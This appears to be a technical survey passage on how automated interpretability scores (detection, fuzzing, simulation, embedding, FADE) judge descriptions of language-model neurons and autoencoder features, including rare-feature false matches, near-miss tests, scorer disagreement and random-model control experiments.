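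The language-model part of the experiment used the final outputs of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL for the 500 most common tokens. The right description of each output is known, because it is the token that the output predicts. On GPT-2 XL, the extra labels lowered ordinary correlation for every output, AUROC for 49% of outputs and balanced accuracy for 9%. Features deep inside a model might behave differently from final outputs, although the simulated neurons gave similar results.

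Real descriptions don't go wrong at random. One that is too broad usually names a wider category, such as "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on an image classifier with categories from WordNet, a database of relations between words. They call the results essentially identical, and the same formulas did fail. But balanced accuracy fell for 65% of neurons with real wider categories, compared with 0% with random extra labels, and AUROC fell for 52%, compared with 17%. The size of the wider categories may explain part of this difference. In a separate check, balanced accuracy fell for 24% of neurons when the labels were doubled at random and for 64% when they were tripled. A detection test can therefore catch a description that is much too broad, but it may give a perfect score to one that is only somewhat too broad.

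Formulas that pass both tests can still differ in how well they rank correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Oikarinen and colleagues measured this on units whose function they knew. On a scale where guessing gives about 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1, ordinary correlation averaged 0.88, IoU and F1 averaged 0.81, and correlation with top-and-random sampling averaged 0.66. Precision averaged 0.80 despite failing the missing labels test, perhaps because few of the wrong descriptions were narrower versions of the right one. Cosine similarity averaged 0.87, but its performance fell almost to zero when the researchers added 1 to every activation of one set of neurons. The next layer of a model could cancel such a shift, so it need not change what the model computes.

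### Why rare features hide false matches

The scores that fail to detect mistakes do so mainly on rare concepts. Suppose a feature fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and a description that is too broad fits those 100 and 100 others. Precision and IoU are both 0.5, compared with 1 for a correct description. AUROC compares each firing passage with each of the 99,900 non-firing ones, only 100 of which fit the broad description. The firing passage therefore ranks higher in 99.9% of pairs and ties in the other 0.1%. If a tie counts as half, AUROC falls only from 1 to 0.9995.

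Balanced accuracy falls by the same amount. If a feature fires in a share γ of passages, doubling the labels of a perfect description reduces its balanced accuracy from 1 to

1 − γ / (2(1 − γ))

which is 0.944 when γ is 10% and 0.9995 when γ is 0.1%. An actual detection test is less informative than this formula, because it uses a small sample. With 100 random non-firing passages, it would include even one of the false matches less than one time in ten.

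Top-and-random sampling causes the same problem for correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random. Extra labels lowered the correlation 93% of the time for simulated neurons that fired on 10% of inputs, but only 23% of the time for those that fired on 1% and 3% for those that fired on 0.1%. When they calculated the correlation over all inputs, extra labels lowered it every time at all three frequencies.

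*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* had already explained this weakness in OpenAI's test with a short calculation. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five passages with top activations and five random ones. If a share n of all passages contain "2001", the chance that one random passage doesn't contain it is 1 − n, and the chance that none of the five does is (1 − n)⁵. The chance that the random passages expose the mistake is therefore

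1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If n, the share of passages that contain "2001", is 0.1%, the random passages in a test have about a 0.5% chance of including one. In the other 99.5% of tests, a description with a precision of only 0.5 could get a perfect score. A test would need about 3,000 random passages to have a 95% chance of including "2001". This calculation leaves out the five top passages. Some of them might mention both years, so a real test could detect the mistake slightly more often, but that depends on the two years appearing close together.

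Rarity also makes an accurate description less useful for finding a feature in ordinary text. Suppose a feature fires in 1 of every 10,000 passages, and a scorer using its description is right on 95% of firing passages and 95% of non-firing ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.95, which would be an excellent detection score. In a million passages, the scorer would pick out 95 of the 100 that fire, along with 49,995 of the 999,900 that don't. Only about 0.2% of the passages it picks out would be real firings. For half of them to be real, the scorer could be wrong on only about 1 in 10,500 non-firing passages.

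The numbers are invented, but the frequency is realistic. Paulo and colleagues say that an autoencoder feature fires on less than 0.01% of the relevant text. Some of the false matches might come from the scorer misreading a correct description, but someone searching a large collection of text would still have to sort through them.

Oikarinen and colleagues note that researchers can still oversample strong activations if they then weight each random passage by the number of passages it represents. This removes the bias but can leave the estimate very unstable. In the example above, suppose the description covers every firing and a test uses 100 random non-firing passages. The estimated precision is 100% if none of the 100 fits the description, but it drops to 1% if one does, because that passage represents about 1% of all non-firing text.

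### Testing descriptions on the cases they name

A more efficient way to find false matches is to write text that fits the description and check whether the feature fires. For "years 2000 and 2001", half of the test sentences would contain "2001", so the mistake would be obvious. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* used this approach on 300 neurons, randomly sampled from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions from OpenAI had scored at least 0.8.

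To measure precision, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and to put each one in a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each token fitted the description. They checked the results by hand and found over 95% of the sentences valid. This test produced the precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 reported earlier, which give an F1 of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so the original descriptions did contain information about when the neurons fire.

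Descriptions of the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. When the researchers inspected 100 descriptions that had missed some firings, they found several patterns:

- At least six of the neurons also fired on the opposite of the described concept. One of them, described as responding to small or minor changes, fired about as strongly on "major" and "enormous".
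- A neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and often failed to fire on weekdays without "on" before them. Its description was therefore too narrow and too broad at once.
- Most of the missed firings were on text with no clear connection to the description, though this text often had a theme of its own, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

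Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score. This seems to suggest that the simulation score is worthless, but the sample can't support such a strong conclusion. All 300 descriptions had scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation gets weaker when one of its variables covers only a small part of its range. A standard formula for the effect is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

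where r is the correlation in the whole population, u is the spread of the selected scores as a fraction of the full spread, and r′ is the correlation to expect in the selection. If r were 0.6 and u were 0.2, r′ would be only about 0.15. A correlation of −0.1 is also close to zero for a sample of this size. If there were no relationship at all, chance would produce one at least that far from zero about one time in twelve. The result is good evidence that the simulation score doesn't help to choose among the top descriptions, but it leaves open how well the score separates good descriptions from bad ones across all neurons.

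Some of the missed firings may also have been weak ones, which OpenAI's claim about its top scores did not cover.

Text written from a description can't reveal what the description leaves out. In one test, *SAEExplainer* (2026), a method for describing autoencoder features, prompts a language model for varied sentences of 15 to 30 words that should activate the feature strongly and clearly match the description. If a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", but its description mentions only "don't", every sentence could activate the feature even though the description misses the "won't" cases. Boggust and colleagues' clarity measure has the same limitation.

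Oikarinen and colleagues add that the concept vector in these tests is usually incomplete. Researchers often compare the generated inputs with a general dataset and treat all of it as lacking the concept, although some of it contains the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining a generated test of precision with a test of recall on existing text, as *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* did.

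### How the explainer's examples cause each mistake

The "buffer" and "food" features from Paulo and colleagues, described earlier, show how the explainer's examples can lead to either mistake. For "buffer", the description based on the strongest examples was too narrow and had a detection score of 0.74, compared with 0.93 for the description based on the whole range of activations. If the test contained equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages, as in their main experiments, a score of 0.74 could mean that the scorer rejected every non-firing passage but recognised only 48% of the firing ones.

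For "food", the description based on the whole range was too broad and had a detection score of 0.54, close to guessing, while the one based on top examples scored 0.89. Random non-firing passages were enough to show that the first description was too broad because nearly all of them contain prepositions and articles. They would be much less likely to show that a description such as "food" is too broad for a feature that fires only on leftovers, because few random passages mention food.

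Across more than 500 features, descriptions based on the strongest examples were better at rejecting non-firing passages but worse at recognising firing ones, especially where the activation was weak. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the strongest activations would not reveal this poorer recognition. The explainer and the scorer would both draw on examples from the same narrow part of the feature's range, so an overly narrow description could get a high score.

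### Near-miss examples

The most direct remedy for false matches is to replace some of the random passages with near misses, which resemble the firing passages but do not activate the feature. For a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", "the bakery opens at six" is an easy negative example, while "they wait at the bus stop" is a near miss. Paulo and colleagues explain that random passages can't show whether a feature fires on a token in general or only in a certain context, because they are unlikely to contain that token.

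Paulo and colleagues suggest using the autoencoder to find near misses. Each feature adds its own direction to the model's state, and features with similar directions often fire on related text. A passage on which a similar feature fires but the described one doesn't can therefore be a hard test of the description. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of descriptions couldn't distinguish a feature from its close neighbours.

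*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a version of this test. For each feature, it takes up to 50 firing passages from across the activation range, 50 random non-firing passages, and up to 50 harder passages on which a similar feature fires but the target feature does not. It calculates the AUROC separately for the random and harder passages, so that success on the random ones can't hide failure on the harder ones. The harder passages must exclude any on which the target feature fires, because similar features often fire together.

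Researchers can also write near misses to test a rival description. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined a feature that fires strongly on worked reasoning, such as subtracting 5 from both sides of an equation. The feature also fired on near misses, which were descriptions of objects and artwork that used words like "cube", "category" and "accurately". It did not fire on some paraphrases of strongly activating passages, such as "The request seeks practical uses for language processing tech." The study concluded that the feature responds to vocabulary rather than reasoning. The paraphrases were as useful as the near misses here, because they showed that the description "reasoning" was too broad, while the near misses showed that it was too narrow.

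Near misses can be hard to make. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026), a study of how the human brain represents images, generated pictures meant to leave out a particular concept. Some of the pictures for "sky" still contained large areas of sky, and some of those for "reflection" included water or glass, even though a second model had checked them. Broad properties were the hardest to leave out. The same could happen in text with a description such as "formal tone", since a model asked for an informal version of a legal notice may write one that is still rather formal. If the feature then fires, the test counts a correct description as wrong.

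Near misses taken from similar features have a different weakness, because features with similar directions can fire on different text. In Zhang and Wang's example from Pythia-160M, the features for "the" and for possessives such as "whose" had similar directions but mostly fired on different tokens, so passages with "whose" would be an easy test of a description that says "the". The difficulty also depends on the autoencoder. A larger one may split a concept into many closely related features, so its descriptions would be tested on harder near misses than those of a smaller one and could score lower without being worse.

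A score on near misses can't replace an estimate of precision on ordinary text. A description might fail on half of the near misses and still produce few false matches in practice, if near misses are rare compared with passages where the feature fires. To estimate how often a description will be wrong in use, researchers would need to know how common each kind of near miss is and how often the description fails on it.

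## When scorers disagree about the same description

A description can score well on random passages and badly on near misses, even under the same scoring method. The scorer's task also differs between methods, so the same description can get a high grade under one method and a low grade under another. Paulo and colleagues measured how closely the methods agree by grading the same 800 descriptions in five ways.

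### Five scores for 800 descriptions

The descriptions covered autoencoder features from four layers of Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B scored them by simulation, fuzzing and detection, using 100 firing and 100 non-firing passages per feature. Paulo and colleagues then calculated Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two scores rank the descriptions. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

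| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.73 | | | |
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | | |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 | |
| Surprisal | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

Ordinary correlations on the raw scores differ from these by no more than 0.02.

Scores agree best when they work at the same level of detail. Fuzzing and simulation both depend on individual tokens, and their correlation is 0.75. Embedding and surprisal both depend on whole passages, and their correlation is 0.79. Neither token-level score correlates above 0.41 with either of these passage-level scores. Detection also uses whole passages, but a language model reads them and can respond to single words, which may be why detection agrees fairly well with both fuzzing and embedding. Paulo and colleagues say that fuzzing and simulation agree because features rarely fire, so simulation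 mostly involves picking out the few tokens on which the feature does.

Given these correlations, and assuming the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, a description in the top half of the 800 on simulation has about a 78% chance of also being in the top half on fuzzing, 65% on detection and 59% on embedding. If the scores were unrelated, each figure would be 50%.

The choice of score can therefore change which way of writing descriptions looks best. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, descriptions based only on a feature's strongest examples had a lower median score on fuzzing than those based on its whole range (0.73 against 0.77), but a higher one on embedding (0.70 against 0.68). Descriptions written by people had about the same medians as Llama's on fuzzing and detection, but a higher median on simulation (0.36 against 0.29). These differences are small compared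 with how much scores vary between features.

### Agreement with human raters

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well a description related to a passage. Raters marked the description as unrelated to the text, vaguely related, incomplete but present in the text, or describing the activation of the tokens. The sample had 81 descriptions and 700 passages, with at least five passages per feature. The average rating had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation, 0.59 with detection, 0.34 with surprisal and 0.32 with embedding.

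This is reasonable evidence that embedding and surprisal agree less with people than the other three scorers, but 81 descriptions are too few to rank those three. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.69 in a sample of this size is about 0.55 to 0.79, which includes the values for simulation and detection. The wording of the options may also have favoured token-level scores, since the highest rating was for describing the activation of tokens. That option only makes sense for a passage on which the feature fires, so the ratings, like those in earlier human studies, may have missed descriptions that were too broad.

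### Four disagreements

The difference between two raw scores is a poor measure of disagreement, because the scorers use different scales. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, the median description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.29 on simulation, so a gap of 0.47 is normal. It is safer to compare each score with the typical score on its own scale and with the score that random descriptions get. The table makes both comparisons for four descriptions that Paulo and colleagues chose as examples of disagreement.

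| Part of the description | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" | Fuzzing 0.90 (median 0.76) | Detection 0.43 (median 0.74, random 0.51) |
| "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" | Fuzzing 0.97 (median 0.76) | Simulation 0.19 (median 0.29, random −0.02) |
| "logical operators and conjunctions" | Simulation 0.73 (median 0.29) | Embedding 0.43 (median 0.68, random 0.51) |
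| "direction, movement, or progression" | Embedding 0.74 (median 0.68) | Simulation 0.04 (median 0.29, random −0.02) |

The URL description has the largest raw gap, 0.78, but its simulation score is well above the random level. The description of linking verbs does no better on detection than a random description would, even though its raw gap is smaller, at 0.47.

The feature with the linking-verb description fires on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because Magento". In fuzzing, the scorer only had to judge whether the marked "is" was the right kind of verb. In detection, nothing was marked, and the description was little help because most English sentences contain a verb that links a subject to further information. The scorer rejected passages on which the feature fires and accepted others on which it doesn't, including one with the words "is better in the long run". Paulo and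 colleagues conclude that the description is specific enough about the token but too vague about the context. The feature evidently doesn't fire on every "is", so a better description would have to specify which ones it fires on.

For the URL feature, the simulation scorer had to predict which parts of each web address activate the feature, and the description doesn't include that information. Suppose a passage of 32 tokens contains a 20-token address, and the feature fires equally on two of those 20. A scorer that predicts the same activation for the whole address gets a correlation of only 0.2. The fuzzing scorer had an easier task. The marked text was usually either the part of a link where the feature fires or text that wasn't a link, so a description that only connected the feature to links was enough to tell them apart.

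High fuzzing scores can also have a cause unrelated to the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests of 500 GPT-2 Small features on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects features and their descriptions. The site had cropped most of the firing passages so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, and found no sign that the language models had followed this rule, though only 16 test items per scorer could have revealed it. Even so, a high fuzzing score with a low simulation score could come from easy test items rather than from a description that is right about tokens.

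The "logical operators and conjunctions" feature fires on the word "plus", as in "Plus my potato bread I made on the ANZAC Day". The simulation scorer correctly predicted activation on "plus" and nowhere else. The embedding vector for that sentence probably reflects baking and a public holiday more than the grammatical role of one word, so it is not very similar to the vector for a description about conjunctions. The low embedding score is therefore mainly due to a limitation of the method. But the high simulation score also depended on a favorable interpretation of the description. In another passage, "plus installation and construction costs", a scorer that applied the description literally could have predicted activation on "and", which is also a conjunction.

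The "direction, movement, or progression" description had the opposite problem. Most of the passages that activate the feature mention motion, so the embedding model could recognise them. The simulation scorer had to find the exact tokens, and the description gave it almost no help because it covers verbs, prepositions and adverbs that either connect clauses or indicate movement. In one passage, the scorer predicted activation on "waited" and on "to" in "to speak", but the feature fired on "to close down".

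### Telling a bad description from a bad feature

A low score can come from a bad description of a simple feature, or from a feature that no short description fits. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proposed four measures that together help tell these cases apart. A language model, usually GPT-4o mini, writes test passages and rates whether passages contain the described concept.

| Measure | Test | Meaning of a low score |
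|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether text written from the description activates the feature more than ordinary text does | The description is wrong or too imprecise |
| Responsiveness | Whether existing passages that contain the concept activate the feature more than those that don't | The concept makes little difference to the feature |
| Purity | Whether the feature's strongest activations are on passages that contain the concept | The feature also responds strongly to other things |
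| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature makes the concept more common in the model's output | The feature doesn't promote the concept |

Faithfulness involves changing the model, so it provides causal evidence that the other three don't. Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula,

G = |2A − 1|

where A is the AUROC, in this case the chance that a passage with the concept activates the feature more than a passage without it. If the passage with the concept wins 80% of the time, G is 0.6. Guessing gives 0, so these scores also can't be compared directly with detection or fuzzing.

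Purity is the average precision of the feature as a detector of the concept. To calculate it, Puri and colleagues rank the rated passages by activation and work down the list, adding up

Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of the passages so far that contain the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all passages with the concept that have appeared so far. Suppose only two passages contain the concept, and they have the highest and third-highest activations. Purity is then ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔, or about 0.83. The passage in second place lowers the score because it activates the feature without containing the concept. Purity therefore drops when a description leaves out some of what a feature fires on, which is the mistake that a description's recall measures.

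Puri and colleagues describe a feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but was given the description "belt". Text written from this description didn't reliably activate the feature, so clarity was low. Responsiveness and purity were high because the description was close to the real concept and fitted the natural passages well. These scores suggest that the feature is simple but its description isn't specific enough. Another feature's description captured its main concept, but the feature also fired strongly on unrelated text, so its purity was low. Puri and colleagues consider that feature clearly polysemantic.

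More direct evidence comes from rewriting the descriptions of the same features. Puri and colleagues did this with Neuronpedia's descriptions for an autoencoder with 16,000 features. Average clarity rose from 0.43 to 0.57, responsiveness from 0.67 to 0.78, and purity from 0.60 to 0.69. Since the features hadn't changed, the original descriptions must have caused at least part of the low scores. The size of the improvement may be overstated, because they had used their own framework to refine the prompt for the new descriptions.

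The same experiment shows how bad descriptions can distort comparisons between autoencoders. Rewriting the descriptions for an autoencoder with 65,000 features raised its clarity from 0.29 to 0.46. This autoencoder scored lower than the smaller one whenever both had descriptions from the same method. But it would have scored slightly higher, at 0.46 against 0.43, if a researcher had compared its new descriptions with Neuronpedia's for the smaller one.

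Low purity doesn't prove that a feature is polysemantic, because a bad explainer can also cause it. When Puri and colleagues compared explainer models, average purity was 0.73 with descriptions by GPT-4o but only 0.35 with those by Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The evidence for polysemanticity is stronger in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where neurons had an average purity of 0.43, compared with 0.61 in layer 20 with the same explainer. Puri and colleagues inspected 50 of the layer 12 neurons by hand and found them highly polysemantic. However, they had tuned their prompt on layer 20, which could explain part of the difference between the layers.

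High simulation scores don't guarantee purity either. Puri and colleagues tested published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by an explainer trained to get high simulation scores. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores did only marginally better than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness, and did worse on purity. Puri and colleagues' own descriptions of these neurons were slightly less clear but did much better on the other two measures. They suggest that training for simulation scores had improved clarity but made the other measures worse.

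These measures also depend on a language model's judgement. Puri and colleagues had several models rate the same passages and compared the results with GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o mini agreed on 93.4% of the passages that GPT-4o had rated as lacking the concept, 79.3% of those in which it was clearly present, and 44.8% of those in which it was partly present. FADE discards the partial cases, where the two models disagreed most, when it calculates scores. But passages without the concept are so common that even a small rate of disagreement matters. GPT-4o found about 243,000 of them, and GPT-4o mini found at least a partial match in about 16,000 of those. By comparison, GPT-4o found the concept clearly present in only about 20,000 passages.

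Later work has also scored each part of a description separately. *From Input to Output* (2026) introduces DAFI, an agent that describes what activates an autoencoder feature, what changing the feature does to the output, and how the two are related. The score for the first part is the harmonic mean of how well the description covers the feature's activations and how well it excludes cases just outside them, so it is low if the description is either too narrow or too broad.

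### Grading a description against another description

Embedding scoring measures how similar a description is to different passages, and the feature's activations determine which passages should be most similar. Another method measures how similar a new description is to an existing description of the same feature. In this method, the activations can affect the grade only through the existing description, so any mistake in that description becomes part of the standard.

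Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this method to evaluate a new kind of explainer in *SAEVerbalizer*. They inserted an autoencoder feature's direction into the internal state of a Gemma 3 model and trained the model's later layers to produce the feature's Neuronpedia description. The explainer can then describe features it wasn't trained on without seeing any passages that activate them. A judge model compared its descriptions of these features with Neuronpedia's. Reference Agreement is the share of features for which the two descriptions agreed.

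The best version reached 52.3% on 1,000 test features. On two test sets with stricter quality requirements, it reached 56.1% on features sampled from the whole autoencoder and 80.5% on features with low index numbers. Before training, the same model scored 1% to 3%. This is good evidence that a feature's direction contains much of the information in its Neuronpedia description, since the explainer had no other information about the test features.

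It is much weaker evidence that the new descriptions are correct. The explainer learned from Neuronpedia's descriptions, so it could also have learned their biases. If they tend to cover only a feature's strongest activations, an explainer that does the same will get a better grade. The same judge model, Qwen3-30B, also selected the training and test descriptions and graded the results, so a type of description that it overrates could pass both stages. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that Reference Agreement doesn't establish whether a description is correct.

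They had good reason to filter the references. Before training, they inspected 200 random features from one Gemma 3 autoencoder by hand. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. They judged Neuronpedia's description accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the 200 features had both a clear pattern and an accurate description. They later checked 50 pairs that had passed the filter and found them generally consistent, but the test results apply only to features that passed it.

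The judge was also lenient. It counted two descriptions as agreeing if one was a subset or superset of the other, or if they had a strong direct association. By this standard, "animal" agrees with "pet", although the two predict different activations. A stricter judge might mark a new description wrong even when it is better than the existing one. For one feature, Neuronpedia has "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new explainer wrote "forever", the word on which the strongest activations consistently occurred. A lenient judge would give the new description no credit for being more precise.

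*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* changed parts of the scoring procedure and found that the resulting descriptions of a feature stayed similar even when their scores varied substantially. Similar descriptions can therefore differ in how well they predict when the feature fires. A researcher could avoid the circularity by giving both the new description and the reference a detection test on fresh passages and comparing how well each predicts the feature's activations.

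### Finding the cause of a gap

Two scores can disagree about a description because they measure different things, as fuzzing and simulation did for URLs. The scorer may also be too weak for the harder task, or the description may be ambiguous enough that scorers read it differently. If the feature is polysemantic, the two tests may have used passages that represent different meanings. The disagreement may also be noise, since two scores that vary between runs can't agree closely even if they measure the same thing.

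Researchers can test whether a scorer is weak by replacing it while keeping the descriptions and passages the same. Paulo and colleagues did this with three models.

| Scorer | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score | Median simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The smallest model gave lower scores on all three methods. Claude and the larger Llama differed mainly on simulation, which fits with simulation being the hardest of the three tasks. A low simulation score from a small model is therefore weak evidence against a description. Chen found a larger difference between scorers on 49 GPT-2 Small features. With the same descriptions and passages, the average simulation score was 0.331 with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, and 0.194 with Llama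 3.1 8B.

A better scorer didn't remove most of the disagreement. On 100 features, replacing Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulation scorer raised simulation's correlation with fuzzing from 0.69 to 0.75, with detection from 0.31 to 0.38, and with embedding from 0.14 to 0.21. With Llama, the correlations were lower on these features than on all 800 descriptions, by at least as much as the switch to Claude raised them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and a current one might simulate better, but the results suggest that most of the gap between simulation and the passage-level scores comes from the difference between the tasks.

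The table below lists common patterns of disagreement and, for each, the most likely fault and a check that could confirm it. "High" and "low" are relative to other descriptions on the same scale.

| Pattern | Likely fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| High fuzzing, low detection | The description identifies the token but not the context | Test passages that contain the same token in other contexts, then add the context to the description and rescore |
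| High fuzzing, low simulation | The description identifies a region of text but not the exact tokens, or the marks give away the answer | Put the wrong marks inside the same phrase as the right ones, and match their number and position |
| High simulation, low embedding | The embedding model misses a single word or its grammatical role | Run detection on the same passages with a language model |
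| High embedding, low simulation | The description captures the subject of the passages but not the tokens | Compare predicted and real activations token by token, and repeat with a stronger scorer |
| Low scores that rise with a stronger scorer | The original scorer was too weak | Change only the scorer, and compare the results feature by feature |
| Two strong scorers give different answers on the same passages | The description is ambiguous | Write out each reading as a separate description and score both |
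| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | The description is close but not specific enough | Rewrite it, and see whether new text written from it activates the feature |
| High clarity, low purity | The feature is polysemantic, or the description covers only part of a single concept | Sort the uncovered firings by theme, and ask a stronger explainer for one description of them all |
| A gap that disappears on fresh passages | Noise | Repeat both scores on several new samples |

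Some of these faults can occur together. The linking-verb description, for example, is too vague about context and might also be ambiguous about which verbs count. It therefore makes sense to change one thing at a time. If a researcher rewrites the description and changes the scorer together, either change could be the cause of an improvement.

Agreement between scorers can also be misleading. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) considers two features that have the same description and fire on the same test passages. Any score that depends only on the description and on where the feature fires in those passages must be the same for both, however differently they behave on other text. For example, two features might both be described as "legal terms", although one fires mainly in contracts and the other in court judgments. If the test passages came from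 documents that activate both, every scorer could give both descriptions a high grade. Both features do respond to legal terms, but a reader looking for the contracts feature couldn't tell from the descriptions which one to choose.

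## Control experiments with untrained networks and unread descriptions

A description can get a high grade from several scorers because the test is easy to pass without it, or because the feature reflects something trivial about the text. A control experiment checks for this by removing what the score is meant to measure and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. If the score drops to the guessing level, it depended on what the researchers removed, but if it barely changes, something else produced it.

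| Control | What it removes | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Give each feature a randomly chosen description | The link between the description and the feature | The scorer doesn't need the right description |
| Leave the autoencoder at random values | Everything the autoencoder learned | Arbitrary directions in the model are as easy to describe as learned ones |
| Randomise the language model, then train an autoencoder on it | Everything the language model learned | The features reflect the text more than the model's training |
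| Answer the test with a fixed rule | The description and the words of the passage | The design of the test gives away the answers |

### Functions with known descriptions

None of these controls requires anyone to know the correct description, but an earlier approach did. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) wrote more than 2,000 functions themselves, so they could describe each one exactly. An explainer could run a function on inputs of its choice but couldn't see the code. Most of the functions transformed numbers or strings. Others imitated neurons by returning the probability that the language model Vicuna-13B gave to a word being associated with a hidden concept. If the concept was "plants and botany", "garden" should produce a high value and "car" a low one. Sixty functions combined two concepts to imitate polysemantic neurons.

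To grade a description of one of these functions, an evaluator model used it to choose which of three input-output pairs the function had produced. For the description "country to capital", the choices might be Germany and Berlin, Germany and Europe, and ruby and red. A description can pass this test while leaving out an exception. If the function returned "undefined" for every country in Asia, "country to capital" would still lead the evaluator to choose Germany and Berlin. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore checked separately whether explainers reported such exceptions.

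The best explainer, an agent that designed its own experiments, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behaviour and miss local details. Current language models would probably do better, but they would still be tested on functions that someone wrote to fit a description. Each of these functions has a correct description, while a real feature may not have one. The benchmark can therefore be used to measure how good an explainer is, but not to determine what a high score on a real feature means.

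### Random descriptions and random autoencoders

Paulo and colleagues' random descriptions, mentioned earlier, had a median fuzzing score of 0.51, which is good evidence that their scorer needed a relevant description. They also ran their procedure on an autoencoder with random weights, and the explainer wrote a new description for each of its features. The median score was 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, compared with about 0.76 and 0.74 for the trained autoencoder. Only a quarter of the random autoencoder's features scored above 0.60 on fuzzing, while three-quarters of the trained one's scored above 0.67.

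A feature with random weights fires when the model's internal state points in a randomly chosen direction. Many unrelated properties of the text can each push the state slightly in that direction, so no short description covers them all. The low scores are therefore evidence that training an autoencoder finds directions that are easier to describe. They don't show whether the language model's training matters, because the model was fully trained in both cases.

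*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reached a less favourable result by fixing only part of an autoencoder at random values and training the rest. These autoencoders had description scores close to those of fully trained ones. In one version, the encoder was fixed at random values, and about 30% of the features still scored above 0.7. This is surprising because the encoder determines when each feature fires.

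An autoencoder with a random encoder fires much like the fully random one that Paulo and colleagues tested, so the two results seem to conflict. The scores may explain part of the difference. On SAEBench's version of the detection test, a scorer that always answered "none" would get 0.71. If *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used the same mix of passages, a score of 0.7 would be no better than always answering "none".

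### Untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained separate autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model at its starting values, before any training
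- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, which had the same mean and variance as the weights they replaced
- the same, but with the original embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but replaced the input vector with fresh random noise every time a token occurred

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and graded them by fuzzing. The scores are AUROCs, so random guessing gives 0.5.

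On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to 0.5. Detection gave a similar result. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap was smaller in larger models. Heap and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated some of the experiments with autoencoders trained on ten times as much text.

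The noise control shows that the fuzzing test does not give everything a high score. It also helps explain why random models score so well. In a random model, the word "record" always enters as the same vector. The random layers scramble this vector, but they use the same weights every time, so an autoencoder can still find a direction that corresponds to "record". In the noise control, "record" enters as a different vector each time, so the autoencoder has no consistent direction to find.

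The argument can be written out for a single random layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix. Suppose that the input x is a mixture of a few active properties z, out of many possible ones, plus some noise ε:

x = Dz + ε

where each column of D is the direction for one property. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The properties z are unchanged, but their directions are now the columns of WD instead of the columns of D. We can look for these new directions in the same way, by training an autoencoder on Wx. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, which this calculation leaves out. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random non-linear networks preserve this kind of structure and may add to it, but they don't claim to know which effect matters more in a language model.

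Description scores can also stay high when an autoencoder represents the model badly. Heap and colleagues trained a much smaller autoencoder on the 1-billion-parameter model, with only four features active at a time instead of 32. It was clearly worse at rebuilding the model's internal state, but its description scores were similar. Each score depends on a single feature, so the average doesn't measure how much of the model's state the features together capture.

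### A measure that did separate them

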